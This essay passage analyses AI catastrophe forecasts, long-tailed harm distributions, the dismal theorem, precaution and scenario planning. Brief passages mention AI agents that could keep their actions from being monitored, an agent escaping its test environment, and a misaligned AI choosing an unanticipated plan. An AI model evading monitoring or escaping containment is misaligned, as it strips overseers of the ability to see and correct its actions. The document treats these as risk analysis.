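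The Delphi definition also covers harm that builds up without any single event. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who noted that if 200 graphic designers each lose a year's income of $50,000, the damage exceeds $1 million. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, enough to reach the top level of the scale, even if society as a whole gained. MIT FutureTech describes that level as running from $100 billion to over $10 trillion and also including authoritarian lock-in. According to the study, small changes to these descriptions could move some risks across the 10% line. Adding up its 24 probabilities would also count some outcomes twice, because an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under two of the risks.

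Only the question about 10% of humanity was nearly the same in 2022 and 2026. The experts' median forecast for 2050 was 5% in the 2022 tournament and 2% on the 2026 panel, but the two groups had different members, so the fall doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

### What weakens small probabilities

Forecasts of AI catastrophe can change severalfold with small changes in the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, about 11 people on each side of the debate estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. When they were asked instead whether more than 60% of humanity would die within five years, from any cause, the medians were 32% and 1%. The sceptics' answer rose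 eightfold, and the ratio between the two groups' answers fell from about 170 to 32.

Respondents may also misread the question. In an early wave of the longitudinal panel, the institute asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many respondents probably misread the question too. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects the panel to recognise it if it happens, could reasonably answer 20% (the average share) or 0% (the most likely share). The institute corrected its report but maintained that the main findings stood.

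Rounding matters most for probabilities near zero. *Value of Precision*, a study of foreign-policy forecasts, found that rounding probabilities into coarse categories consistently made them less accurate. A respondent who thinks in whole percentages has to round 0.08% to either zero or 1%, and 1% is more than twelve times too high. The way researchers combine answers can also change the result substantially. If 99 experts say 0.01% and one says 10%, the median is 0.01% but the mean is 0.11%. The tournament and the longitudinal panel report medians, while the Delphi study reports means.

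Feedback from events could correct such errors, but rare events provide very little of it. In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), forecasters gave a 0.4% chance of a major attack of this kind before 2025. None occurred, which is consistent with almost any low forecast.

The Brier score, the usual scoring rule, barely separates low forecasts even when the event happens. Someone who had said 0.1% would get a penalty of 0.998, and someone who had said 1% would get 0.980. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for rare events, because it would give these two forecasters penalties of 6.9 and 4.6, and an infinite penalty to anyone who had said zero.

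The tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on questions about distant dates. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median 3% chance that AI would kill 10% of humanity by 2100, compared with 12% for the whole group. But the top fifth was only five people, and predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting events.

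Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that such probabilities make vague intuitions look rigorous. They argue that no validated method produces a probability of extinction, so a government that acts on one cannot explain it to the public. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the longitudinal panel. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

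*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues that the disagreement among experts reflects differences in worldview, and that this is no reason to stop assigning probabilities. This is a fair point, since a government that refuses to use a number must still decide how much to spend. But a 2% estimate should be trusted only about as much as the reasons behind it, and a policy that would be wrong if the probability were 0.2% or 20% needs better support than a survey median.

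A forecast can also cause people to prevent what it predicts. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cite Anthony Fauci's warning in June 2020 that American COVID-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. They think the warning should not be judged by its accuracy, because Fauci was describing what might happen if nobody acted. Some members of the 2026 panel, by contrast, gave low probabilities of mass death because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. If governments decide against those rules because the probabilities are low, the forecasts will have been too low. The Delphi study reduces this problem by asking for separate forecasts with and without new safeguards.

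### What can be scored now

Some of the panel's other forecasts can be checked soon. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is fast. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's previous wave, which included forecasts of how long a task AI will be able to complete on METR's tests.

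Short-term questions about AI can show which forecasters understand its near future. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* points out that such questions can help predict a catastrophe only if the events they cover are early steps towards one. A forecaster who predicts fraud losses well may know nothing about a catastrophe with a different cause.

Forecasting the same harm at several sizes would give a closer test, because the smaller harms occur often enough to score the forecasts. The institute began doing this in September 2026 with its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, for which several AI models make new forecasts every week. Harford reports that the sizes range from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The models put the probability of the largest harm below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These forecasts are close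 to the experts' view, but this is weak confirmation because the models search the web before they answer and may find the experts' forecasts there.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to learn how well this skill extends to other kinds of question. One other kind is the conditional question, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AI progresses rapidly. Conditional forecasts are useful for planning, but nobody can score them unless the condition comes true, so the panel's forecasts for the rapid scenario can't be tested if progress is slow.

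Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would do. For example, if governments restrict AI mainly after alarming accidents, catastrophes could be more common where AI is restricted than where it is not, even if every restriction makes a catastrophe less likely.

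## Arguments from long tails to existential risk

A common argument for giving priority to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, is that a catastrophe could be unlikely and still account for most of the expected harm from AI. The argument has four premises:

1. The severity of AI disasters is long-tailed.
2. Human extinction lies on that tail.
3. Governments should rank their options by expected loss.
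4. Some of those options would reduce the risk of extinction.

Even if the harms of advanced AI are long-tailed, it doesn't quite follow that preventing extinction deserves priority over preventing smaller harms, because the far end of a long tail can account for a great deal of the expected harm or almost none of it.

### How long the tail has to be

Suppose AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people follow a Pareto distribution, and that any result above 8 billion deaths counts as extinction.

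| Tail index | Chance that such a disaster kills everyone | Share of expected deaths that comes from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 23 billion | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 in 8 million | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,800 | 50% |

A tail index of 1.5 gives a long tail by any definition, but a government that ignored extinction would overlook only about one expected death in 8,500. The argument works only if the index is about 1 or below. Nobody has measured the index for AI, but most published estimates for wars and epidemics are in that range, so the argument is somewhat persuasive for anyone who thinks AI disasters will resemble them.

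Placing more value on the future can raise extinction's share of the expected loss, as a longer tail can. If extinction is 1,000 times as bad as 8 billion deaths, because it also prevents all later generations, it makes up about a tenth of the expected loss even with a tail index of 1.5.

### Extrapolating from wars to extinction

Sceptics can use the same curves to argue that extinction is very unlikely. Vasco Grilo, who has fitted distributions to deaths in wars and other conflicts, did this in an online exchange with a forecaster. The forecaster had given a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that AI causes extinction. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade. He used an average tail index of 1.60 from fits to battle deaths, which makes an event ten times as bad about 2.5% as likely (10^(−1.6)). Extinction is ten times as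 bad as losing a tenth of humanity, so the chance of losing at least a tenth would have to be 6% divided by 10^(−1.6), or 239%. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, Grilo concluded that the 6% was far too high.

The calculation depends on what the 1.60 measures. It is close to Clauset's 1.53 for wars between states, which suggests that it is a density exponent. If so, the tail index is only about 0.60, an event ten times as bad is 25% as likely, and the implied chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is 24%. That is much higher than the forecaster believed, but it is possible.

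The forecaster answered that superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or no one, so its effects would not follow a power law. Extrapolating from wars assumes that the same mechanism operates at every scale. If extinction would be a dragon king, an extreme event with its own mechanism, the curve for wars provides little information about it.

This answer rebuts the arithmetic, but it undermines the long-tail argument. If AI catastrophe has its own mechanism, the long tails of wars and epidemics are no longer evidence for it, and the 6% needs support from an account of how AI would kill everyone. The forecaster also gave only about a 0.1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity without killing the rest. These figures imply that an AI disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity would have a 98% chance of killing everyone, and only a 2% chance of being limited by a partial failure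 or a successful defence. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were less extreme. Their median forecasts made near-extinction about a quarter as likely as the loss of a tenth of humanity.

In Grilo's longer analysis, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, the estimated risk of extinction depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Grilo took yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, as a share of the world's population, and fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years. The median estimate of the yearly chance of extinction was zero, but the 95th percentile was 5%. Grilo points out that a 5% yearly risk would have given humanity almost no chance of surviving those six centuries.

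He trusts Pareto distributions more when they are fitted only to the far end of the tail. Years with higher conflict death tolls are rarer, and their frequency falls much faster once the toll exceeds about 0.1% of humanity. A curve fitted to the 32 worst years therefore gives a yearly chance of extinction of about 9 in a trillion. A curve fitted to nearly half of all the years gives about 1 in 8,000, which is more than ten million times as high.

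The very low estimate is less secure than it appears from the 32 data points. The worst years are in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, and successive years of one war are not independent evidence. Historical records also omit most early conflict deaths, so Grilo scaled up the recorded deaths using rough guesses from the researcher who compiled the data. For the first half of the seventeenth century, this correction multiplies them by about twelve. Without it, the worst years would be in the two world wars.

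Grilo accepts that dragon kings could make the tail longer than his curves suggest, but replies that it could also be shorter. He would want extraordinary evidence before giving an AI conflict a decent chance of causing extinction. The historical record is a reasonable starting point for estimating the danger from wars fought with AI, but a poor one for estimating the danger from an AI system that acts against everybody, because no past conflict was like that.

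### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), the economist Martin Weitzman tried to show that a long tail can overwhelm every other consideration. He called this result the dismal theorem. The paper is about climate change, but the mathematics applies to any threat that could destroy most of what people consume.

Let c be future consumption per person, with today's level set to 1. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is c^(−γ), where γ is the measure of risk aversion in Jones's model of AI and growth. Marginal utility rises without limit as c approaches zero. Apart from ordinary discounting, expected marginal utility is how much consumption society should be willing to give up today for each unit of a small, certain gain in the future.

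Now let z = −ln c, so that z grows as consumption falls and marginal utility becomes e^(γz). Suppose beliefs about z have a power-law tail with index α, so their density falls as z^(−α−1). The tail's contribution to expected marginal utility is then proportional to

∫ e^(γz) × z^(−α−1) dz = ∞,

where the integral runs to infinity. It is infinite because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. For example, if γ is 2 and α is 3, the density falls by a factor of 16 between z = 10 and z = 20, while marginal utility rises by a factor of 485 million. If beliefs about z were normal, with a known mean and variance, the density would fall fast enough to keep the result finite.

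Weitzman derives the power law from uncertainty about a parameter, as in the earlier example of an unknown accident rate. He assumes that log consumption is normally distributed but that people have to estimate its standard deviation from n observations. Their beliefs then have a power-law tail with an index of roughly n. More observations shorten the tail, but expected marginal utility is infinite for any finite n.

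The proof is valid, but the infinity comes from levels of consumption at which nobody could be alive. Suppose people have a hundred observations with a standard deviation of one half, and γ is 2. Beyond moderate losses, the probability density falls faster than marginal utility rises until consumption is about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's level. At that level, the whole world would consume a few millionths of a cent a year.

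An infinite expected loss is also useless for ranking options. With γ above 1, expected utility in this model is minus infinity both under a policy that halves the probability of every extreme outcome and under one that has no effect.

### Nordhaus's objection

The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem needs much more than a long tail. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), he concluded that its conditions do not hold in many uncertain situations. One condition is that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) illustrates this with an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the chance of an impact is 10^(−1,000,000). In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing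 them would be ruinously expensive.

The other condition is that the tail is long enough. Weitzman makes the extreme assumption that the logarithm of consumption follows a power law. If 1/c, where c is consumption, instead follows a power law with tail index α, expected marginal utility is infinite only when γ is at least α.

Nordhaus looked for such tails in economic history, using ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the periods, and the tail index of these falls was 4.2. He concluded that the theorem would hold only if people were more risk-averse than they normally are.

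His evidence is weaker than he suggests. He says γ has to exceed the index plus one, but his index is based on the survival function, so γ only has to reach the index. For falls of more than 70%, he estimated an index of 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. Economists often use values of γ between 2 and 3, so this estimate does not rule out an infinite result. But the estimate includes a run of overlapping observations from Liberia's collapse, and national disasters may be a poor guide to a global one.

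### The limit decides the answer

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) also argues that marginal utility should have an upper limit, because zero consumption usually means death, which is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. With such a limit, the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe is finite, and a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a long one.

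In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level. He compares an exponential and a Pareto distribution for T, both of which give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The Pareto gives a 1.7% chance of more than 20°C, compared with 0.0045% for the exponential. But moderate warming is more likely under the exponential, which gives a 36% chance of more than 2°C, compared with 23% for the Pareto.

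The table uses his formulas with γ at 2. It shows expected marginal utility when marginal utility stops rising at different levels of loss.

| Loss of consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the limit comes early, the thin-tailed distribution gives prevention the higher value, because it makes moderately severe losses more likely and the worst losses count for little more than those. Pindyck is therefore right that a large budget for prevention does not require a long tail. If the limit comes late, the long-tailed distribution gives the higher value, and the size of that value depends mainly on where the limit is.

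Weitzman anticipated this difficulty and set a limit on marginal utility by asking how much consumption people would give up to avoid a small chance of death. If a life is worth 100 years of consumption and γ is 2, marginal utility stops rising when consumption has fallen by about 99%. If civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, it stops rising at about 99.9%. In the table, moving the limit from 99% to 99.9% raises expected marginal utility nearly fivefold under the Pareto distribution and makes no visible difference under the exponential. Weitzman argues that the limit therefore replaces the infinity with a very large number that depends on a value nobody knows.

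A limit on the size of a physical event does not necessarily limit the harm it causes. Nordhaus argues from ancient climate records that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. Weitzman replies that the welfare loss from such warming would still have no meaningful limit. The same problem arises for AI if people count the loss of humanity's future as well as the deaths.

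*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) describes the problem as a race between falling probabilities and rising damage. Even a long tail of temperatures would hardly affect policy if the damage were mild enough. For example, a standard economic model put the damage from 10°C of warming at 19% of output. After two centuries of 2% annual growth, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to lowering growth to 1.9% a year. Similarly, a long tail in the number of computers that an AI fault disables matters little if people can restore each one cheaply.

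Nordhaus proposes a test that avoids arguments about infinity. Suppose a city designs its building rules for the worst earthquake in a hundred years and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. It then repeats the analysis for the worst earthquake in a thousand years, then ten thousand. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, the city can ignore still rarer earthquakes. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no rule is best. AI developers could apply the same test to a safety budget by adding rarer and worse disasters to the analysis and checking whether the best budget stops changing.

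### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Even with a finite limit, ranking options by expected loss can let a tiny probability determine the choice. Suppose one programme is certain to save a million lives, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing a future with 10²⁰ lives. The second programme ranks higher because its expected benefit is 100 million lives, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such choices fanaticism.

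One objection is that people cannot estimate probabilities this small. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from one in a quadrillion, yet that difference would reverse the choice here. Another objection is that anyone could win an argument about priorities by describing larger stakes. Weitzman adds to this worry by arguing that the vaguer the probability of an extreme event, the less a cautious society can ignore it. If vagueness raises a threat's priority, the threats with the least evidence may get the most money.

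One remedy is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Defenders of expected value reply that the result then depends on how people divide the risks. If 10,000 training runs each carry a risk slightly below one in a million, a government that assessed each run separately would ignore them all, even though the total risk is nearly 1%.

Defenders also have a more general argument. Most people would give up 1% of their chance of success to double the number of lives they might save. If they make the same trade 2,000 times, the chance falls to about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade was wrong, or accept that each option was better than the one before it even though the last is worse than the first.

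This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a consistent rule, but it matters less for real decisions. After 2,000 doublings, the number of lives at stake has more than 600 digits. Starting from a single life, 33 doublings are enough to reach everyone now alive, and the chance of success is still 72%. People can therefore accept every trade available on these terms without ever betting on a tiny probability.

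The objection also has limited force against AI policy as a whole, because experts' median forecasts of mass death are closer to one in a hundred than one in a trillion. It applies better to individual contributions. If a researcher's career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it saves an expected eight lives among people now alive but will probably make no difference. However, the wider effort consists of many such contributions, so anyone who thinks it is worthwhile should not dismiss one only because it is small.

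### Whether prevention works

Expected loss shows how bad a problem is, but a government choosing between programmes needs to know how much each one would reduce that loss. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If asteroid impacts had an extremely long tail but nothing could stop the largest asteroids, the tail would be irrelevant to policy.

Suppose AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, which amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, and ordinary AI accidents will kill another 5,000 people. Extinction then accounts for 94% of expected deaths. Suppose also that a billion dollars could either cut the chance of extinction by 1% of its current value, saving 800 expected lives, or prevent a fifth of the accident deaths, saving 1,000. Preventing accidents would be the better use of the money, at least for someone who counts only people now alive.

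The case for prioritizing existential risk depends on evidence that particular measures would work against the worst outcomes. A government can observe whether a measure reduces ordinary accidents, but it has to infer the effect on extinction risk from an account of how the measure would work. If extinction would have a different cause from smaller disasters, there is less reason to expect that measures tested on those disasters will prevent it.

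### Ruin and precaution

Some writers think that expected loss is the wrong guide when survival is at stake. Under the precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues, anyone who proposes an action that might cause ruin for everyone must show with near-certainty that it is safe. The principle applies only to harm that is both systemic and irreversible. Taleb and colleagues would use it to restrict genetically modified crops severely, but they regard the possible harm from nuclear power as more limited and better understood.

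The main argument is that repeated exposure to a small risk of ruin makes ruin likely over enough years. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% yearly risk leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 leaves a 99% chance of surviving a century, but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. The argument does not depend on a long tail, because it works even if ruin is the only bad outcome.

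Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That follows if the risk stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% a year and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the chance of never being ruined is about 82%. The argument is therefore strongest if every new generation of AI brings a new danger that nobody learns to reduce, and weaker if AI poses one dangerous transition, after which the risk is low.

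They also argue that ruin is permanent, so the loss is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it. This leads to the same problem as the dismal theorem. Stopping AI might leave people with fewer defences against a pandemic or an asteroid, which could also cause ruin. If every option carries some chance of an infinite loss, then every option's expected loss is infinite, and people have to compare the probabilities of ruin instead.

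Critics reply that delaying AI as a precaution would also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. To save as many lives among people now alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0075 percentage points. Someone should therefore accept the delay if they think a year of safety research would cut the risk by a whole percentage point, but not if they think the total risk is one in a million. Jones models a similar trade-off between growth and extinction in more detail.

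One developer stopping on its own may also fail to remove the risk. If five companies are developing the same dangerous technology and one stops, the other four can still cause the disaster. The danger could even increase if the most careful company stops and its customers and staff move to its rivals. A company or country that wants to follow the precautionary principle may therefore have no option that rules out ruin. This is a good reason to seek a joint agreement, but it does little to justify taking avoidable risks in the meantime.

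Taleb and colleagues keep the precautionary principle narrow so that people cannot use it to block reasonable risks, but most of the disagreement about AI is over whether the principle applies to it.

### When catastrophe seems likely

Some people who worry about AI do not regard catastrophe as a tail event, because they think it is fairly likely. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* includes a survey of 42 people interested in the subject. On average, they gave a 23% chance that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if anyone built artificial general intelligence. They also estimated the probability of each of six steps towards catastrophe, such as safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that looked attractive to use. Multiplying the average answers gave 19%. Among the 14 respondents who described themselves as experts, the two figures were 39% and 30%.

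If the probability of catastrophe were 20% and the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be 1.6 billion deaths. The case for priority would then need no assumption about a tail index, and objections to tiny probabilities and infinite utilities would no longer apply. It would still need measures that work and good reasons for the 20%. The survey is weak evidence for that figure because it is small and drew on communities already concerned about AI. The essay itself suggests that people who find AI worrying are more likely to become experts on it.

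The essay argues that such averages are misleading, and gives a best estimate of 1.6%. Its reasoning is that a catastrophe requires every step to happen, so one unlikely step is enough to make the total risk low. Suppose there are three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average risk is 12.5%, but half of the eight combinations give a risk below 1%. The one combination where every step has a probability of 90% accounts for 73% of the average.

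This is a good reason to think that the true risk may be much lower than the average, but a government that cannot tell which combination is real should still use the average, 12.5%, to calculate expected deaths. Even at 1.6%, there would be a case for action, since 1.6% of 8 billion people is 128 million expected deaths. The essay agrees and says that most measures that were cost-effective before its analysis will probably remain so.

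The wide range of possible risks also makes research more valuable. In the three-step example, learning that one step has a 10% probability would cut the average risk from 12.5% to 2.5%, and learning that it has a 90% probability would raise it to 22.5%. The essay therefore recommends finding out whether AI systems are easy to align with their developers' intentions, which it treats as the best early sign of whether the world faces a high or low risk.

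## Safety planning when rare events carry most of the harm

Most safety engineering relies on learning from incidents. Engineers record what went wrong, find the cause, fix it, and check the next year's record to see whether the fix worked. If AI harm is thin-tailed, this approach deals with nearly all of the harm, because accidents like those already on record do nearly all the damage. But if rare events do most of the damage, developers and governments also have to prepare for accidents that nobody has seen, often without a reliable estimate of their probability.

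### What learning from incidents leaves out

In a thought experiment popular among AI safety researchers, a fire insurer earns $2.5 million a month. Its claims follow a power law with a tail so long that the expected loss is infinite. After every big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent that kind of fire. Fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so the $5 million fires that used to come once a year stop within a few years, and the $25 million fires that came once a decade stop within a few decades. The insurer has prevented 95% of fires, but its expected loss is still infinite because it has done nothing about the largest ones. The medium-sized fires that served as warnings also no longer occur.

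(Taken literally, those sizes imply a tail index of about 1.4 and a finite mean. For an infinite mean, the once-a-decade fire would have to be at least ten times as large as the yearly one.)

Real losses have a limit, since an insurer can't lose more than the value of everything it covers. Whether preventing smaller fires makes the insurer profitable depends on how high that limit is. Suppose fires above $5 million come once a year on average, those above $50 million once a decade, and so on, up to a limit of $10 billion. These fires cost an average of $43 million a year, while the insurer earns $30 million. Preventing every fire between $5 million and $50 million would eliminate 90% of the fires but only 27% of the cost, and the insurer would still lose money. With a limit of $1 billion, preventing the same fires would cut the average annual cost from about $31 million to $20 million and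 turn a loss into a profit.

If the losses were thin-tailed, the repairs would be enough on their own. For example, if the part of each loss above $5 million followed an exponential distribution with a mean of $5 million, preventing the fires that cost less than $50 million would remove more than 99.9% of the total cost.

Losing the warnings that small fires provide is a weaker objection to the repairs than it seems. After the repairs, the insurer has a 37% chance of going ten years without a fire above $5 million, and its managers could easily mistake such a quiet decade for safety. But if large fires have different causes from small ones, the small ones revealed little about them anyway. If they share causes, the small fires were useful warnings, but fixing their causes would also have prevented some of the large ones. Losing the warnings matters most when small fires reveal general carelessness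 or keep people willing to pay for safety, but don't reveal what would cause the largest fire.

### When small and large failures share a cause

In the branching process described earlier, where each failure can trigger others, small and large outbreaks begin in the same way and differ in size only by chance. Halving the number of initial failures therefore halves the number of outbreaks of every size. This means that learning from small incidents works well even if the tail is long, but it works badly for a fault that lies dormant in a widely used model and then affects every user at once, because such a fault causes no smaller incidents to learn from.

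A large failure can also have an ordinary cause. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, made a mistake while installing new software. For about 45 minutes, its system sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market. Knight lost more than $460 million and did not survive as an independent company. Installation mistakes are common, so Knight could have learned from smaller ones, but no firm prevents them all. An automatic limit on the total value of orders would have contained the loss whatever the mistake was.

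The smaller failures before the attack on Hugging Face were also related to it, but OpenAI's repairs did not prevent the attack. Small failures that share a cause with a larger one help people prevent it only if somebody identifies that cause correctly.

Fixing failures one by one can also be unworkable because there are too many possible causes. A self-driving car with 100 subsystems has about 1.2 billion combinations of six that might interact badly. If each repair covered only one combination, engineers would never finish. In practice, many failures come from one weak component, such as a classifier that mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding it, so a better classifier can prevent failures in many situations at once. Such repairs affect how often the car fails more than how much harm one failure can do.

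Some researchers doubt that blunders reveal much about the worst AI outcomes. They argue that extinction would require a system that competently pursued a harmful aim, and that such a system would handle rare situations well. Others reply that a system can remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong aims in them. On either view, a falling rate of ordinary mistakes would be poor evidence about the system's aims.

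### Delay, absence of evidence and the preparedness paradox

In his textbook, Hendrycks warns against waiting for certainty before acting on a tail risk, treating a lack of past disasters as proof of safety, and dismissing precautions because the disaster never came. All three warnings are sound, but each has an exception that matters for AI.

Waiting has value if it brings information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI agent is dangerous. If it is, it will eventually cause a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, and there is a 5% chance that this happens in the first year. A safeguard would prevent the disaster at a loss of 20 units, and a year of research would show whether the danger is real. Acting now means losing 20 units. Waiting means an expected loss of about 7, with 5 from a possible disaster in the first year and 2 from the one-in-ten chance of needing the safeguard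 later, so it is better to wait. If the disaster would instead mean a loss of 10,000 units, the expected loss from waiting is about 52, and it is better to act now. The two options are equal when the loss from the disaster is about 3,600 units.

If the year of research would leave the question unresolved, waiting adds 5 units of expected harm and leaves the same decision to make. Hendrycks's warning is therefore strongest when people are waiting for accidents to provide the evidence, since it can take centuries of accidents to reveal a long tail, and weaker when experiments could answer the question soon.

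Early action can also address the wrong danger. A rule written for the chatbots of 2022 would probably not have covered a thousand agents sharing a message board. Measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as better monitoring or a tested way to shut a system down, avoid much of this problem. A developer can also delay the risky step rather than the precaution, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

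Seeing no sign of a danger is stronger evidence of safety when a real danger would probably have been noticed. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that an AI agent can escape from its test environment. If a search would find an existing escape route 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the tester's estimate to 9%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the estimate barely falls, to 47%. A deliberate search that finds nothing is therefore usually stronger evidence than a year without incidents, when perhaps nobody was looking. But even a search of monitoring logs is weak evidence if agents can avoid triggering alerts. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that agents at OpenAI could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

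The preparedness paradox is that a successful precaution can look unnecessary. Programmers spent years fixing date faults in computers before 2000, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the work was needed. But anyone selling a useless precaution can also claim that it prevented a disaster. When disasters are rare, their record seldom shows whether a precaution worked. If a safeguard cuts a yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of thirty years without a disaster rises only from 74% to 86%. Supporters of a precaution should therefore state in advance what else it ought to change, such as how many staged attacks it stops or how quickly staff cut off a runaway agent, and then measure that.

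### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose planning for catastrophes that have never happened by pairing people who write detailed disaster scenarios with insurance underwriters who estimate the probability and cost of each one. They call this dark speculation. The American government already does part of this for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, it gave insurers the street corner, time and wind conditions for a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and asked them to estimate their losses.

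Each round of the process has the same steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a company or a non-profit, writes a scenario that shows how one event leads to the next.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates into a total expected loss.
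5. It publishes the scenario and the new estimates, then starts again.

The scenario should include at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In an imagined nerve-agent attack on the New York subway, for example, an AI company might notice the attacker's questions and alert the authorities, who could then watch laboratories for the materials. Writing the scenario can therefore suggest a defence even if nobody trusts the estimate of how likely the attack is.

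The mathematical model divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that only God knows about. Speculation moves events from the last group into the imagined group, and history moves them into the observed group. Let λ be the yearly rate of an imagined catastrophe, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that an analyst who does not speculate systematically thinks of it anyway. That analyst's average error is

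(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

If a catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion, its expected cost is $200 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it has a 75% chance of leaving it out, and so will underestimate the yearly loss by $150 million on average.

This formula measures error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true expected cost. If the true cost were $50 million, the underwriters would be wrong by $150 million, while someone who ignored the scenario would be wrong by only $50 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors and discuss communities that are too anxious. Their main safeguard is to separate the writers from the underwriters, so that the person who finds a story frightening doesn't also decide how likely it is. That seems sensible, but underwriters have no claims data for AI catastrophes and could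 share the writers' blind spots.

Specifying an attack scenario down to the street corner and time of day makes its losses easier to estimate, but it also makes the scenario extremely unlikely. The underwriters therefore have to judge a whole family of similar attacks, and the agency has to avoid counting the same attack in more than one family.

The model also fits long tails less well than one would expect from its purpose. Its proofs use the expected value of e^(sZ), where Z is the loss from one event, and this is infinite for every positive s if Z is long-tailed. The results about average losses need only a finite mean, so they still hold for many long-tailed distributions. The results about variance fail for a Pareto distribution with an index of 2 or below. Asking underwriters how likely a loss is to exceed each of several amounts would be more useful than asking for an average.

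Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The model treats catastrophes as independent, but they may cluster or trigger one another. Attackers could learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI could choose a plan that nobody had written down. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, although secrecy would make it harder for experts to share what they know. Nobody has yet tried the full process on AI, so its value is unproven. Still, insurers already do the hardest part for terrorism, and even rough scenarios can reveal defences that a list of past incidents would not.

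### Building up expected harm from its factors

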